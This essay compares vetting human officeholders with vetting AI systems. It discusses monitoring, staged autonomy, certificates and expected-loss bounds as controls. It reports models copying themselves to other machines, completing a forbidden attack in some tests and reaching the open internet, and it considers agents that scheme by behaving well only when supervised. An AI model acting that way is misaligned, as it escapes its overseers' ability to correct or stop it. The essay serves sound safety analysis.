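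AI systems lack some human motives, which is partly an advantage. Models do not betray people for money, ideology or ego, according to an article in Lawfare, a national security publication. They also have no gambling debts that someone could exploit. But examiners lose a familiar warning sign, because money problems figure in most refusals of contractors and a model has no finances to check.

AI systems also lack people's fear of punishment. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, notes that organisations can build some of their controls on staff into software, for example by requiring a separate approval before an agent acts. But organisations also rely on employees' concern for their careers, reputations and professional duties, and agents do not face penalties as people do. Much of the good conduct in the human record comes from people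 who had something to lose, so we should expect an AI system without such concerns to behave less well than the record suggests.

People who vet candidates for a clearance can learn from millions of earlier holders, and Mukunda had about forty presidents to compare. No AI system has held supreme power, so there is no base rate for abusing it. For modest roles, such as fixing software, developers can gather a large record quickly, but one model's record only roughly predicts how the next will behave. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, which the same company built, each did better than the other on one of two tests of conduct.

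Becoming president does not make a person more intelligent. The next AI model to receive wider access, however, may be much more capable than the last, so examiners have to assess new abilities and new access at the same time. Carlsmith recommends making the two changes separately. He would trust a kind, honest person with a chance to rob him more readily than he would trust the same person after they had taken an untested drug to increase their intelligence. Under his approach, developers would make a model more capable while it is still confined, test it again, and only then give it more access. This becomes harder as models improve, because an AI that is extremely good at persuasion may be unsafe even to talk to.

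Developers must also get the step from safe to dangerous situations right each time they build a more powerful system. If each step carries a 1 percent chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in twenty steps is about 18 percent. The risk at each step could fall if developers learned from early successes, or if trustworthy systems helped them test later ones.

Copies of a model may all fail together. Suppose that each of 1,000 officials has an independent 1 percent chance of being willing to betray the government. Suppose also that a model has a 1 percent chance of being willing, and that the government runs 1,000 copies of it:

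| | 1,000 officials | 1,000 copies of one model |
|---|---|---|
| Average number willing to betray | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that none are willing | 0.004% | 99% |
| Chance that all are willing | Practically zero | 1% |

If one official in 100 is a traitor, a government with 1,000 officials has about ten. It can survive that many, and the other 990 can help to catch them. If the 1,000 were instead copies of one AI system that all acted alike, there would be a one in 100 chance that all of them were traitors, and the government might not survive that. The two-person rule, which requires two people to approve an action, would also protect much less. The chance that both would be willing to betray the government is one in 10,000 for two independent officials, but one in 100 for two copies.

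This comparison exaggerates, because copies of a model don't always act alike. GPT-6 Astra completed the forbidden attack in some of AISI's runs but not others. Martin and Mercer suggest having models from different vendors check one another, which would help unless those models shared a weakness. Copying also has an advantage, because examiners who test one copy learn about all the others, whereas a commander who certifies one airman learns nothing about the next.

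The best reason to expect AI vetting to do better than human vetting is that power is easier to withdraw from a model. A developer can stop a model within minutes, without a hearing, and the model has no army or family to take its side. But a company that had replaced its accountants with agents would be reluctant to switch them off, just as officers short of staff kept unfit men on nuclear duty. Pistillo and colleagues also cite research in which models showed early forms of copying themselves to other machines. A model that did this outside a test might be out of its developer's reach, and unlike a human ruler, who eventually dies, it could keep running indefinitely if it had enough computers.

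### Why human failures do not doom AI vetting

The human record doesn't support the pessimistic argument either, which holds that vetting AI systems must fail because human vetting fails and AI systems are harder to judge than people. Nobody has shown whether clearance decisions predict conduct, and an examiner who stops only six of ten abusers is still well worth having.

Some causes of failure in human vetting matter less for AI systems. An agency never learns how the applicants it rejected would have behaved, but a developer can keep testing a rejected model alongside the ones it released. Researchers can also create as many deceptive models to study as their budgets allow, whereas spies are too rare to study in large numbers.

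Aldrich Ames's reasons for spying arose twenty-three years after the CIA hired him, and Martin and Mercer note that most known insiders turned only after joining. By contrast, a developer can keep a model unchanged by ending its training once it is in use, and can retest it every week. The model's conduct may still change if someone gives it new information, rewrites its instructions or tampers with it, but developers can monitor most of these changes more easily than an employer can monitor changes in an employee's life, such as a divorce.

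Other causes of failure apply to Goneril, Bob and an AI system, because no examiner can watch any of them use a power they have never held. These causes matter most when nobody can check the holder of the office, and much less when the holder is audited and supervised.

### Clearances and apprenticeships for AI systems

Researchers who compare AI systems with trusted staff mostly propose checks that continue after the system starts work. Paul Martin, who once headed the British government's centre for protective security advice, and Sarah Mercer say that much of personnel security has little evidence behind it, and that none of the usual checks on job applicants transfers directly to an AI system. They loosely compare the document that a developer publishes about a model to a CV, and suggest that a public body could keep the equivalent of a criminal record. Monitoring after appointment transfers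 more easily.

The adjudicative guidelines for security clearances have the same problem. Three of their thirteen headings apply to an AI system almost unchanged: dishonesty and rule-breaking, mishandling protected information, and misusing computers. A few others have loose equivalents, such as asking who trained the model instead of asking about foreign influence, but the headings on alcohol and drugs have none.

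Pistillo and colleagues are right that an AI agent with access to secrets can do the same kinds of damage as an employee, by leaking them or sabotaging work. They report that the Pentagon's AI platform has more than 1.3 million users, so this is already a practical question. They call the risks from AI and human insiders "functionally indistinguishable", which describes the damage, but the signs that might predict it are quite different. Their recommendations don't depend on the comparison, and would be sensible even if security clearances had never stopped a spy. They want the government to test each model in the setting where it will work, monitor it throughout, limit what it can do, and define in advance what conduct will end its access.

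Another group of proposals treats an AI agent as a trainee. In *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), an agent gains authority over one skill at a time, after it has shown competence at that skill and a person has approved the increase, which the person can later reverse. This is a good way to judge ability, but a scheming agent would be careful to perform well under supervision, so an agent's supervised behavior doesn't show how it would act unsupervised.

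*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al.) proposes certificates that would address a different weakness, the pressure on examiners to pass a candidate. An outside body such as AISI would issue them, and the developer would have to convince it that the agent stays within the stated level of autonomy. That body would have less reason to pass a doubtful candidate than a company with a release date would, or than British officials had when the prime minister had already announced his ambassador.

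Shajari proposes tying an agent's authority to evidence that is both valid and applicable to present conditions. Suppose tests show that a trading agent is safe in calm markets, and then the market crashes. The agent hasn't changed, and the tests were accurate, but they no longer apply. Shajari's system would lower the agent's limits or require a person to approve its trades. It would also reject any order queued under the agent's old authority. Galba's record in Spain was also accurate, but it no longer applied once he became emperor.

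So far Shajari has tested the design only on simulated trading, and does not claim that it prevents harm in general. The design also depends on someone noticing that conditions have changed and knowing which evidence the change affects. A program can measure volatility in a market, but it would be much harder to detect whether a model had begun to believe that nobody could stop it.

### Power that can be taken back

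A grant of autonomy is modest if people can notice misuse and withdraw the power before the damage becomes serious. Suppose an agent that issues refunds saves a shop $2,000 a week. It could misdirect at most $1,000 a day, and staff check the accounts every seven days. If there is a 5 percent chance that the agent is untrustworthy, the expected loss before anyone notices is at most 5 percent of $7,000, or $350. Even with a 20 percent chance, it would be at most $1,400, which is less than the agent saves in a week, so the shop could reasonably use an agent that it had barely vetted.

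In general, the expected loss is at most *p* × *h* × *t*, where *p* is the chance of misuse, *h* is the most harm the agent can do in a day, and *t* is the number of days before someone stops the agent. Vetting lowers *p*, limits on access lower *h*, and monitoring lowers *t*. The shop can measure *h* and *t* fairly well, so it doesn't need a very accurate estimate of *p*. But if the agent can also alter the accounts, nobody may ever notice the misuse, so *t* has no upper limit. The decision then depends almost entirely on *p*, which examiners know least about.

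A series of small grants of power can add up to one that nobody can reverse. Lear could have taken back the first castle he gave away, but not the sixth. One company can switch off its AI agents and hire people again, but a whole economy might be unable to once the people who knew the work had retired. Each company would have judged its own grant correctly, but none would have vetted the AI systems for the power those systems held collectively.

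AI systems may also gain power that nobody meant to give them. Vetting assumes that an institution controls the office and can leave it empty, as the Air Force could when it removed Major Hering from his course. In 2026 several models reached the open internet because of a mistake in a test's setup. If a model can break into other computers, it may have much more access than its developer approved, so examiners have to judge it for any power it could take.

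Neither side of this debate wants to hand irreversible power to an AI system built with today's methods. Carlsmith is not trying to build an AI fit to be dictator. He hopes that less capable AI systems, which follow instructions and which people can still correct, will help make the next generation safe. Yudkowsky and Soares think developers should stop making AI more capable, because continuing will produce systems that can take such power whether or not anyone offers it. The human record cannot settle this disagreement, because no human candidate has ever been able to become far more capable than all of the examiners.
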